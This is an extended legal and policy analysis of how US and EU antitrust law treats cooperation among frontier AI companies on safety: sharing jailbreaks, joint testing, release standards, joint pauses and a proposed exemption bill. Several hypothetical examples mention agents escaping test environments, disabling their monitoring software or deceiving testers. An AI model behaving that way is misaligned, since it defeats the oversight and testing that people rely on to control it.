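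The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explains how this happens. A company cuts its price to win customers before its competitors react. If they would immediately see and match the cut, the company gains little and may leave its price alone. Sharing release plans could have a similar effect in AI. If Google knew that OpenAI had no major model coming before March, it would have less reason to hurry its own model or lower its prices.

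The statement comes from the government's case against Agri Stats, a company that collected data from competing meat processors and sent them detailed reports on each other's business. The government's economist found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise prices marked as low in the reports as to cut prices marked as high. Pork prices fell by up to 14.7% after pork processors stopped taking part. No court ruled on these findings, because Agri Stats settled before trial. The company had already failed to get the case dismissed without a trial, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case* (2026).

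According to the Justice Department, an exchange is more dangerous to competition when the information is commercially sensitive, detailed, recent and reliable. The proposed settlement addresses several of these features. It would require Agri Stats to stop sharing non-public prices, share little data about individual companies, use information that is on average at least 45 days old, and sell most of its reports to anyone who wants them.

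A good jailbreak warning has to be detailed, recent and reliable. A 45-day delay would make it nearly useless, and averaging several jailbreaks would make no sense. The legality of the exchange therefore depends mainly on its content. A competitor learns little about prices, costs or release dates from a description of an attack, so sharing one is fairly safe legally. Companies could, however, easily delay and combine statistics on incidents.

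A neutral intermediary such as the Frontier Model Forum can help by removing details that reveal the sender's plans. But using an intermediary doesn't by itself make an exchange lawful. Agri Stats was an intermediary, and by auditing the processors' figures it made them more useful for coordination. Letting only security staff see the information is a stronger protection, because the people who set prices and release dates then can't use it.

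The Justice Department also warns that sharing efficient methods can weaken innovation if competitors quickly copy them. This could apply to safety, since Anthropic would gain less from developing a new filter if it had to give every one to its rivals. The problem is smaller in a voluntary exchange, because Anthropic can withhold a filter that gives it an advantage.

### What courts have made of safety arguments

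The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price for new work, allowing them to discuss fees only after a client had chosen an engineer. The Society argued that price competition would lead engineers to design inefficient, needlessly expensive structures and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this safety defence, calling it a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. The trial court had not examined whether the Society's argument was true, and the Supreme Court held that it didn't need to, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and judges could ask only whether an agreement promoted or suppressed it.

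The engineers' responsibility for public safety made no difference. Badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Act. Industries that want an exemption have to ask Congress. In *Alston*, the Court again rejected the argument that restraints should be exempt because they "serve uniquely important social objectives" (quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston*).

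The engineers' case doesn't rule out cooperation on safety. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself is dangerous. Any engineer could still refuse to bid, and the Society could ask for permission to adopt a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. In a footnote, the Court also accepted some restraints on marketing that protect the public, if they don't harm competition, but its example involved a maker of hair products and a dealer rather than competitors. AI companies therefore have a stronger argument if they say that sharing jailbreaks improves each of their products than if they say that competition makes them careless.

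Courts are more sympathetic to safety standards. In the Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), steel companies wanted to keep plastic pipes for electrical wiring out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, paid their expenses and directed their votes with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal to approve plastic lost by 394 votes to 390.

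The jury found that the leading steel producer had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. This belief had some scientific basis, since burning plastic might give off toxic fumes. The jury still held the company liable and awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million in damages, before tripling. The Supreme Court decided only that the company wasn't immune from the lawsuit.

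The Court observed that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or buy some products. But it also said that safety standards can benefit competition considerably if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure stops members with a commercial interest from biasing the result. Most lower courts therefore judge standards under the rule of reason.

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would need such a procedure. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic chose a test that open models were bound to fail, Meta or Nvidia could argue that the three companies had done what the steel companies did. Sincere concern about open models would not be a complete defence. The three companies would be safer if independent experts chose the test, published their reasons and heard objections from the developers it affected.

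### Article 101 and the EU's exemption

European antitrust law also applies to American AI companies because it covers foreign firms with customers in the EU. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, according to Hua and Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021). They examined fourteen kinds of AI cooperation and concluded that designing them carefully should avoid serious antitrust problems.

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. If an agreement is harmful by its nature, such as a price-fixing cartel, it restricts competition by object, and the authorities don't have to prove any effect. Unlike an American per se rule, this doesn't rule out a defence. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement if the companies can prove that it meets all four conditions:

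- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit.
- It doesn't let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

These conditions give companies more room to make safety arguments than the American rule of reason does, because progress counts as a benefit in its own right. But the burden of proof is heavy, and "indispensable" is a stricter standard than the American one.

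Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, even a one-way disclosure can break the law. If a Google executive tells OpenAI when Google's next model will come out, the Commission may presume that OpenAI uses the information, unless OpenAI clearly objects or reports the conversation. The guidelines suggest giving sensitive information only to a "clean team", whose members have no role in commercial decisions, or to an independent trustee.

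Under the guidelines, an agreement on standards normally doesn't restrict competition if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. A standard that fails one of these conditions isn't automatically illegal, but the companies need to assess its effects. The guidelines also have a chapter on sustainability agreements, under which some benefits to society count if the affected consumers share them. AI companies might argue by analogy that preventing a disaster benefits their customers along with everyone else.

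### Five kinds of cooperation compared

The table applies these rules to five activities. Its ratings are judgements about a typical example of each, because no decided case exactly matches any of them.

| Activity | United States | European Union | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a vulnerability | Low risk, under the rule of reason | Low risk if the content is technical | Each company repairs its own product and keeps control of its prices and releases |
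| Testing a rival's model | Low risk for public models, higher for unreleased ones | The same, and a clean team would help | Testers may learn what a future product can do and when it will go on sale |
| Adopting a common severity scale | Low to moderate risk, under the rule of reason | Low risk if the process is open and use is optional | The companies agree on how to measure a problem but not on what to do about it |
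| Requiring members to meet a release standard | Moderate to high risk, probably under the rule of reason | Outside the guidelines' conditions for standards because it is compulsory | Members agree not to sell models that fail, and small developers may find the tests hardest to afford |
| Agreeing to pause | High risk, possibly illegal per se | Probably a restriction by object, and hard to exempt | The companies stop competing on new models for as long as the pause lasts |

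The antitrust risk rises as companies give up more of their own decisions. After a warning about a jailbreak, each company can fix its model, limit access or do nothing. Under a release standard, it can no longer sell a model that fails. During a pause, it may not be able to develop even a model that would pass.

The details of each arrangement can change this order of risk. Letting a competitor test an unreleased model could be riskier than using a common severity scale, because the competitor gets the kind of information that the Justice Department considers sensitive. The law on such testing is also less certain, according to Felstead's March article, discussed below. A severity scale could also become riskier if the Forum's members promised to withdraw any model with a critical jailbreak, because the scale would then be a release standard.

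Even an optional scale can affect sales. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court noted that an engineering society's codes were only advisory but had "a powerful economic influence". If customers came to rely on severity ratings, a company could seriously harm a competitor by persuading the Forum to overstate the severity of the competitor's jailbreaks.

A release standard carries much more antitrust risk if the companies behind it punish developers that don't follow it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run cloud services that other AI developers use. If they jointly refused to host any model that wasn't certified under the standard, a developer could accuse them of a group boycott, which courts sometimes treat as illegal per se. Each cloud provider would face much less legal risk if it decided independently which models to host.

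### Whether the companies may agree to pause

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, published by Lawfare, the lawyer Felstead (2026) makes the fullest case for doubting that a pause would be legal. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. If a court treated it as a restriction of output, it would be illegal per se, and the court wouldn't consider the companies' safety reasons.

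The risk depends on how companies organise the pause. In a longer paper, Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assessed four versions of the scheme by Alaga and Schuett, in which a failed safety test triggers a pause:

- In a voluntary pause, each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little risk because there is no agreement.
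- In a pausing agreement, the companies sign a contract to stop when any of them fails a test. This could well be illegal per se.
- With a mutual auditor, each company signs a separate contract with the same outside tester, which tells them all when to stop. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- Under a legal requirement, the companies pause because the law tells them to. This doesn't violate antitrust law.

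Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties for cheating would make a pause by rival companies harder to break, but they also make it legally riskier because they are good evidence of an agreement. Anthropic said in June that companies would need to verify that the others had stopped. But in the complaint against Agri Stats, reproduced in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), the government objected to audits partly because they reduced distrust and "cheating" among competitors.

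OpenAI's charter raises a similar problem. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Felstead argues that carrying out the promise might therefore create an unlawful agreement.

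In September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI progress (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They say the coordination largely took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing AI and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it.

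The plaintiffs' hardest task is to prove an agreement. Several executives can praise the same essay without promising each other anything, and courts don't treat parallel behaviour alone as a conspiracy. The private talks about a standards body could help the plaintiffs if the companies also used them to discuss limits on development, but talking about standards isn't a promise to slow down. The plaintiffs' case would be much stronger if the companies had signed an agreement to pause, with outside checks.

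The companies could argue that the per se rule shouldn't apply to a signed pause. Courts sometimes set the rule aside when they have little experience with a type of agreement or when an industry needs some cooperation to have a product at all. Sports leagues, for example, must agree on rules. That comparison is weak because AI companies already sell their products without agreeing to pause. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that only a failed test can trigger.

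Even if the companies won that argument, a court would apply the rule of reason, and they would still need to show a benefit to competition. The usual argument for a joint slowdown is that competition pushes companies to take risks that none of them wants. The Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument from the engineers.

A better argument for a joint pause would be that it improves product quality. Suppose testers find that agents from every leading company can escape from their test environments, and that customers can't tell which products are safe. A company that stops selling its agents to fix them may lose customers to one that doesn't. A short joint pause could let all the companies fix their agents without that risk. But a plaintiff would reply that the companies could restrict competition less by publishing their test results and letting customers choose.

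This reply is weaker if the main victims aren't customers. A business might buy a cheap agent that is slightly more likely to attack someone else's computers. Felstead concedes that AI's risks may be different in kind, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the transaction. This is the strongest reason for a court to distinguish a pause from a ban on bidding. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who didn't hire the engineer, and the Court considered public safety in the bidding case. A judge would have to decide that the scale of the danger justified a new exception, even though the Court has twice left such exceptions to Congress.

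Earlier antitrust cases suggest that AI companies would take a legal risk by agreeing to slow development. The US government sued American carmakers in 1969 over an alleged agreement to hold back pollution controls, and settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those cases concerned holding back cleaner technology, whereas an AI pause would aim to delay dangerous technology. That difference matters morally, but Article 101 expressly lists limits on "technical development" among its examples of prohibited agreements.

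In the EU, a pause would also have trouble meeting the last condition for an exemption. Anthropic wants every developer near the frontier to stop, because otherwise the least careful could take the lead. But the more complete the pause, the more it eliminates competition on new models. A short pause on one dangerous capability, with the companies still competing on everything else, would be more likely to qualify than a general slowdown.

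The companies can lawfully join in asking the government to impose a pause, even if they can't agree to one themselves. American law protects joint efforts to persuade the government to restrict trade, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Allied Tube*. Even the subscribers suing the companies don't object to them asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A law requiring everyone to pause would remove most of the antitrust problem, but Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

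### Legal risk and the fear of it

A company may avoid cooperation that a court would allow, because even winning a lawsuit is expensive. Suppose the court in the subscribers' case found that a slowdown had cost 30 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year. The damages would be $360 million, or $1.08 billion after tripling. Even a 2% chance of losing would have an expected cost of about $22 million, before legal fees. The company would bear that cost, while most of the benefit of a safer AI industry would go to other people.

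Officials have given companies some reason for caution. Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April 2026 that his staff discussed information-sharing and collaboration in AI "every single day", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. Federal antitrust agencies had also withdrawn their guidance on such cooperation. Even if federal officials are lenient, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue.

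There is good evidence that antitrust fears of this kind exist in general. In a 2014 statement meant to reassure companies, the FTC and the Justice Department acknowledged that some might hesitate to share cyber-threat information because their advisers had warned them about antitrust law. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) quotes the statement.

The evidence about AI companies is thinner. Anthropic told a US government agency in 2024 that clearer antitrust rules would help determine "whether and how" companies could work together on safety standards. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, Lawfare, 2026) suggests that fear of regulators might explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. The International Center for Law & Economics later cited both as evidence of the problem in comments to the antitrust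 agencies. But Felstead's suggestion is a guess, and the companies had other good reasons to keep unreleased models from a competitor.

The companies' actions suggest that uncertainty about antitrust law slows some cooperation without stopping it. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, three months after the agencies withdrew their guidelines for collaboration between competitors. The cross-tests, the joint detection of copying and the severity scale all followed. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate their fear of antitrust law, since an exemption would be valuable to them and the law gives them an excuse for refusing to share.

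The fear of antitrust liability is most plausible for a pause, where case law firmly supports the lawyers' warnings. It doesn't explain well why a company would keep quiet about a jailbreak. A company that described the attack, left out its business plans and sent the warning only to security staff would face little legal risk, even without new guidance.

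## Attempts to give safety cooperation legal protection

AI companies that fear an antitrust suit can ask the government for an opinion on their plans, look for general guidance, or ask Congress for an exemption. These opinions often take months, the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidance in December 2024, and a proposed exemption has met strong opposition in Washington.

Meserole has given the most specific evidence that the companies need legal protection. In testimony quoted by Schnabel and Crane, he said the Forum's members took "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

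### Asking the government in advance

The Justice Department's business review procedure lets companies describe a plan and ask whether the Department would challenge it. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), companies only notify the government of a joint venture and don't wait for an answer.

| Route | What companies disclose | Time | What they gain |
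|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review | The plan in detail; the Department publishes the request and its answer, but can keep sensitive material confidential | Often months | A statement of whether the Department currently intends to sue |
| FTC advisory opinion | The plan in detail; the FTC publishes its opinion | Often months | The FTC's view, which it can later withdraw |
| NCRPA notification | The members' names and the venture's nature and aims, which the government publishes | Companies file within 90 days of signing an agreement | Liability for actual damages only, not triple |

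None of these routes gives immunity. A customer or a state attorney general can still sue over a plan that the Justice Department has approved.

Joint safety testing could qualify as a venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA), according to Felstead. A court would then have to judge it under the rule of reason, and if the companies had notified the government of the venture, they would owe only actual damages instead of triple. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it wouldn't protect a joint pause. Congress extended similar protection to standards organisations in 2004. That might help the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but the 2004 law limits damages only for the organisation, not for the companies that take part.

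Schnabel and Crane think all three routes are poorly suited to a live threat. A review that takes months is little use against a copier that can change targets within a day. NCRPA notification is generally unavailable to a researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' models and wants to call a colleague at another company rather than set up a formal venture. Because the legal analysis depends on the facts of each case, company lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies freely.

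This objection is weaker for standing arrangements. A business review of the Forum's information-sharing agreement, for example, could have covered many later warnings. The agencies can also work faster. In March 2020, they promised to answer requests about COVID-19 health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

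### The guidelines that the agencies withdrew

From 2000 to 2024, companies could consult the agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. They explained how officials would assess a joint project and included a general safe harbour. Officials would presume a project lawful if the project and its participants together held no more than 20% of each affected market. The safe harbour didn't cover agreements that were illegal per se.

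The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. The agencies argued that the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and that their safe harbours had no basis in the antitrust statutes. The International Center for Law & Economics replies that the safe harbours never changed the law and only identified projects that officials were unlikely to challenge. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

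The 20% limit would probably not have helped the leading AI companies much, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together almost certainly exceed it in any market for frontier models. Even the 25% limit ICLE proposes for joint research would be too low for them, though it could help two small developers that wanted to test each other's models. The leading companies mainly lost the agencies' explanation of how they would judge a larger project.

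In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments by 24 April on possible new guidance. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Competitive Enterprise Institute were among those that urged the agencies to address cooperation on AI security.

Abbott (2026), a former FTC general counsel, makes one of the more detailed proposals in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*. He wants the antitrust agencies to state that they will ordinarily not challenge joint work on objective technical and safety goals, such as common testing methods, shared categories for incident reports, and coordination on signs of abuse. Companies would have to keep unrelated commercial information out of the exchange. The proposal would not protect naked agreements on price or output, or companies that use safety as a pretext for a cartel. Even this sympathetic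 proposal would therefore leave a general slowdown open to antitrust challenge.

In April, the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. The agencies had not issued guidance on AI security when Schnabel and Crane wrote in the summer. In September, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Antitrust experts were still calling for guidance in November.

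Because guidance wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, Schnabel and Crane want Congress to act as well.

### What the Banks–Schiff bill would protect

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced an exemption on 23 July 2026. The bill, published as Schiff and Banks (2026), *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, covers six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity that one of them controls, steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens US national security.
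- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a CBRN or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or causes its operators to lose control of it, with serious consequences for security, health or safety.
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, contain or shut it down, for example by deceiving them.
- AI improves itself or other AI without human direction, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the dangers above.
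- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries.

The bill therefore covers loss of control more explicitly than the Forum's public description of its own agreement does. The bill's list would also cover a jailbreak that reveals how to grow a dangerous virus. It would not usually cover an American start-up copying Claude to build a cheap chatbot, unless the copying created one of the listed dangers.

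The bill would protect companies that exchange information or assistance, including software, data and staff, or that agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI. They wouldn't need to belong to the Frontier Model Forum, because the bill covers any "non-Federal entity", a term that includes private companies and state and local governments. SpaceXAI or a small start-up could exchange warnings with OpenAI on the same legal terms as Google.

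Companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though the bill defines that phrase to let an insubstantial part of the action serve other purposes. Recipients would have to use what they receive for security and adopt reasonable internal controls against other uses.

Suppose Anthropic and Google discover that their newest agents can disable the software that monitors them, and agree to postpone both releases by six weeks. Before the delay begins, they must send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice describing the danger and the delay, but they don't need his approval.

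If a customer then sues, the two companies must show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and solely to reduce the risk. Test results from before the agreement would help them. An email in which a Google manager welcomed the delay because Google's model was behind schedule would hurt their case. The exemption is an affirmative defence, so companies can raise it in court, but it doesn't stop anyone from suing them.

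The purpose test could cause the most trouble in cases of copying, the threat that the sponsors emphasise. Companies that jointly block a Chinese copier protect both national security and their own sales. A court would have to decide whether the commercial motive was more than insubstantial, and the companies could not be sure in advance how it would rule.

### How narrow the exemption is

The bill covers self-improving AI and lets companies limit training together, so its provision on delays could protect some versions of the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September. Two descriptions of the bill leave this out. Claims Journal described it as a narrow carve-out for sharing information, and *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, presents it as a defence against Chinese espionage.

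The bill also limits delays less strictly than information sharing. It states that its protection for sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, or exchanges of price or cost information. It has no such list for agreements to delay, which only have to pass the purpose test. It also sets no maximum length for a delay.

The public might not know that a delay was under way, because the Justice Department would have to keep the companies' notice secret. The department could use the notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Confidentiality makes sense for the technical details of a dangerous flaw, but less so for the companies' names and the length of the delay, which customers and smaller competitors would need to challenge it. The NCRPA, by contrast, makes the members and aims of a notified venture public.

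Even if the companies proved their purpose, the government could still stop them by showing that their actions would probably increase AI security risks overall. Showing harm to competition would not be enough. Risks might increase if a delay let a less careful developer take the lead.

The bill also doesn't settle what the Stored Communications Act lets companies reveal about customers they suspect of copying, and it doesn't affect Article 101 in Europe. Companies that joined a worldwide pause under an American exemption could still be fined in Europe.

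### The bill's progress in Congress

Representative Bob Latta, a Republican, proposed a similar exemption in the House. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* protected exchanges of information and assistance to coordinate strategies for delay, whereas the July bill would also expressly protect agreements to delay. Latta and the Democrat George Whitesides then sponsored the House version of the July bill. It had nine co-sponsors, five Republicans and four Democrats, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). The House sent it to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and in August FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) listed no later action.

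The sponsors had a better chance with the annual defence bill, which Congress regularly passes. On 15 September, Claims Journal cited a person familiar with the matter as saying the exemption was already in the bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. The headline says only that they "sought" to add it, which suggests the provision may have run into trouble.

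Congress was still considering the defence bill on 17 November, when Tiahrt (2026) called for a version that would not harm the AI chip industry in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*. These accounts do not show whether the exemption was still in the bill by then, so companies could not plan on it.

### The precedent for cyber threats

The sponsors used the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as their model. The 2014 government statement on sharing cyber threats had not removed companies' doubts, and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later. Schnabel and Crane think the Act made the law much clearer, though it may have changed little about what was legal.

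The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to spread warnings about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. Companies could send warnings to such a centre, but a policy plan can't exempt companies from antitrust law.

| | 2015 cyber-sharing Act | Banks–Schiff bill | Centre proposed in 2025 |
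|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Signs of cyber threats, and defences against them | Six AI security risks | AI security threats to critical infrastructure |
| Joint delays | Not covered | Covered, after notice to the Justice Department | Not part of the proposal |
| Legal protection | From antitrust claims and some other liability | From antitrust claims only | None of its own |

The 2015 Act already helps with some AI threats. If an intruder tries to steal model weights through a company's network, the network addresses involved are ordinary signs of a cyber threat. But a finding that a model deceives its testers is hard to describe as a cyber threat when nobody has attacked anything. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act also covers relevant safety research, but thinks the uncertainty justifies an express exemption for AI.

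The Act also shows that such protection can depend on repeated renewal. In February 2026 Congress extended the Act only until the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A draft House bill on AI would extend it through fiscal year 2035, but political objections have helped to delay a long renewal, Roll Call reported. The Banks–Schiff bill has no expiry date, which would give companies more certainty but leave Congress with no fixed occasion to check whether they had abused the exemption.

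### Whether an exemption is needed

The companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver. OpenAI's Lehane saw no need for one. That view is sound for sharing warnings and for most joint testing. Anthropic's Amodei asked for antitrust permission to coordinate a slower pace of development, which carries much more legal risk.

Schnabel and Crane, who helped develop an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, give an example of a delay that works only if companies act together. Suppose three American companies have models with similar hacking skills, and one limits its model to trusted partners so that Chinese developers can't copy it. If the other two release theirs to everyone, the Chinese developers can copy those instead. Any company that held back alone would also lose sales. The same problem arises if companies want to give government testers more time before release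 than the 30 days a recent executive order requested.

Opponents fear that the largest companies would use an exemption to protect themselves. Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). He was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. The same day, the Republican senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley rejected an exemption. Hawley said it would let three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together", according to a Politico report reposted in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026). The Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests that the administration's position had hardened by October.

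Ferguson's point about combining the two requests is important because an agreement to slow down would do little by itself to keep competitors out. If only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google slowed down, Meta or a start-up could catch up. But if the three also won regulations that were costly for smaller developers, they could compete less with each other without much fear of newcomers.

In November, the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026) asked antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The most common answer was to reject an exemption but welcome guidance, including faster replies to requests for business reviews. One expert noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another expected Congress to write rules that technology would soon make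 obsolete. The Chamber, a business lobby, selected the experts and did not give their names or a count of their answers, so the survey is more useful for its arguments than as evidence of what most specialists think.

Guidance is a reasonable answer for information sharing, but it doesn't fully answer the Chamber's question, because customers could still sue over a joint slowdown. One of the experts suggested a more consistent alternative, in which the government regulates AI in advance so that companies don't have to agree on limits among themselves.

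Congress could also separate the two halves of the Banks–Schiff bill. The protection for sharing information includes explicit bans on the worst abuses and follows a law that companies have used since 2015. The protection for delays is new and much riskier for competition. Felstead has suggested amending the NCRPA to let companies limit output in response to a specific danger, through a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review. The bill allows some review by the Justice Department, but it would need an end date for each delay and a public version of each notice to meet Felstead's other two conditions.

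## How the tests firms apply before sharing differ from those proposed for rival states

Even with an antitrust exemption, AI companies would have to decide which safety findings to give their competitors. Governments face a similar choice when they consider working on AI safety with a rival country. Researchers have published criteria for governments, but the companies' criteria can only be inferred from what they do.

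In some areas the two sets of criteria lead to opposite conclusions. American companies share jailbreaks with each other, but a government would have good reason to keep them from a rival state. Joint work on verification, meaning ways to check that another party is keeping its AI commitments, is more useful to governments than to companies.

### Five tests inferred from the companies' behaviour

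No frontier AI company has published the conditions under which it tells competitors about a safety problem. The five tests in this table are therefore inferred from what companies have shared and avoided sharing.

| Test | Where companies seem to have applied it | Where they seem to have relaxed it |
|---|---|---|
| The finding concerns a severe risk to the public | The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers key risks to national security and public safety | Joint detection of copying also protects the sales of ordinary products |
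| The recipient can act on it | In 2024 Anthropic warned competitors whose models had the same weakness as Claude | SpaceXAI could act on many warnings but is outside the Forum's channel |
| Sharing it gives away few commercial secrets | OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025, and their abandoned 2026 deal also left out unreleased ones | OpenAI published some internal training measurements in November 2026 |
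| The recipient will use it only for safety | The Forum's agreement permits nine uses | A company that publishes a finding can't control how others use it |
| The legal risk is acceptable | Forum members avoided discussing how to counter distillation | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchanged signs of copying while the law on customer records was unsettled |

The evidence is strongest for the test about commercial secrets, because OpenAI and Anthropic left out unreleased models both times they negotiated access. It is weaker for the test about severity, because jailbreaks can be dangerous and are also easy to share, and companies might share them for either reason.

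A more revealing case would be a dangerous finding that a company would lose money by disclosing, such as an unreleased model's new ability to design viruses. There is no public record of a company warning others about such a finding. This suggests that commercial cost can outweigh severity when companies decide what to share, though they may give such warnings privately.

Google DeepMind's safety framework comes closest to putting these tests in writing. If a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety, the company aims to tell the appropriate governments. What it tells them depends on confidentiality, security and "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The company only "may also consider" telling other organisations. The review scored the framework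 50% on sharing with industry and government because of vague wording such as "may" and "aim to".

### What companies say about publishing safety research

A company can also share a finding by publishing it, which reaches every competitor at once, including those outside the Forum. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. It also expected that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important, and it promised to encourage others to adopt its safety research.

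That policy assumes a company can tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, but often it can't. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique but also helped turn language models into profitable chatbots.

OpenAI's newer principles contain no comparable promise about publishing. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that the company would work with others on new risks. He also expected periods when OpenAI would have to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" (competing projects to build artificial general intelligence) to solve serious safety problems before going further. Competitors can take this as an offer of help in an emergency, but they can infer little from it about what OpenAI will share at other times.

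In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nevertheless released some internal measurements from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, according to 央广网's *“模型太强而不敢发布”？* (2026). These measurements are more commercially sensitive than most safety research. He proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one basis for industry safety standards. Perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and models below 0.8 had shown breakthroughs in cybersecurity and mathematics. By the usual definition, perplexity can't be lower than 1, so these figures must use a different scale.

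Altman said he hoped the industry could agree on common limits. Companies can't agree on a limit without knowing what it measures, so OpenAI had a reason to accept a commercial loss that it might not accept for an ordinary warning. The loss was probably modest because the two models named were several generations old.

Google DeepMind had become more restrictive about publishing the year before. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals. The embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's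 *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

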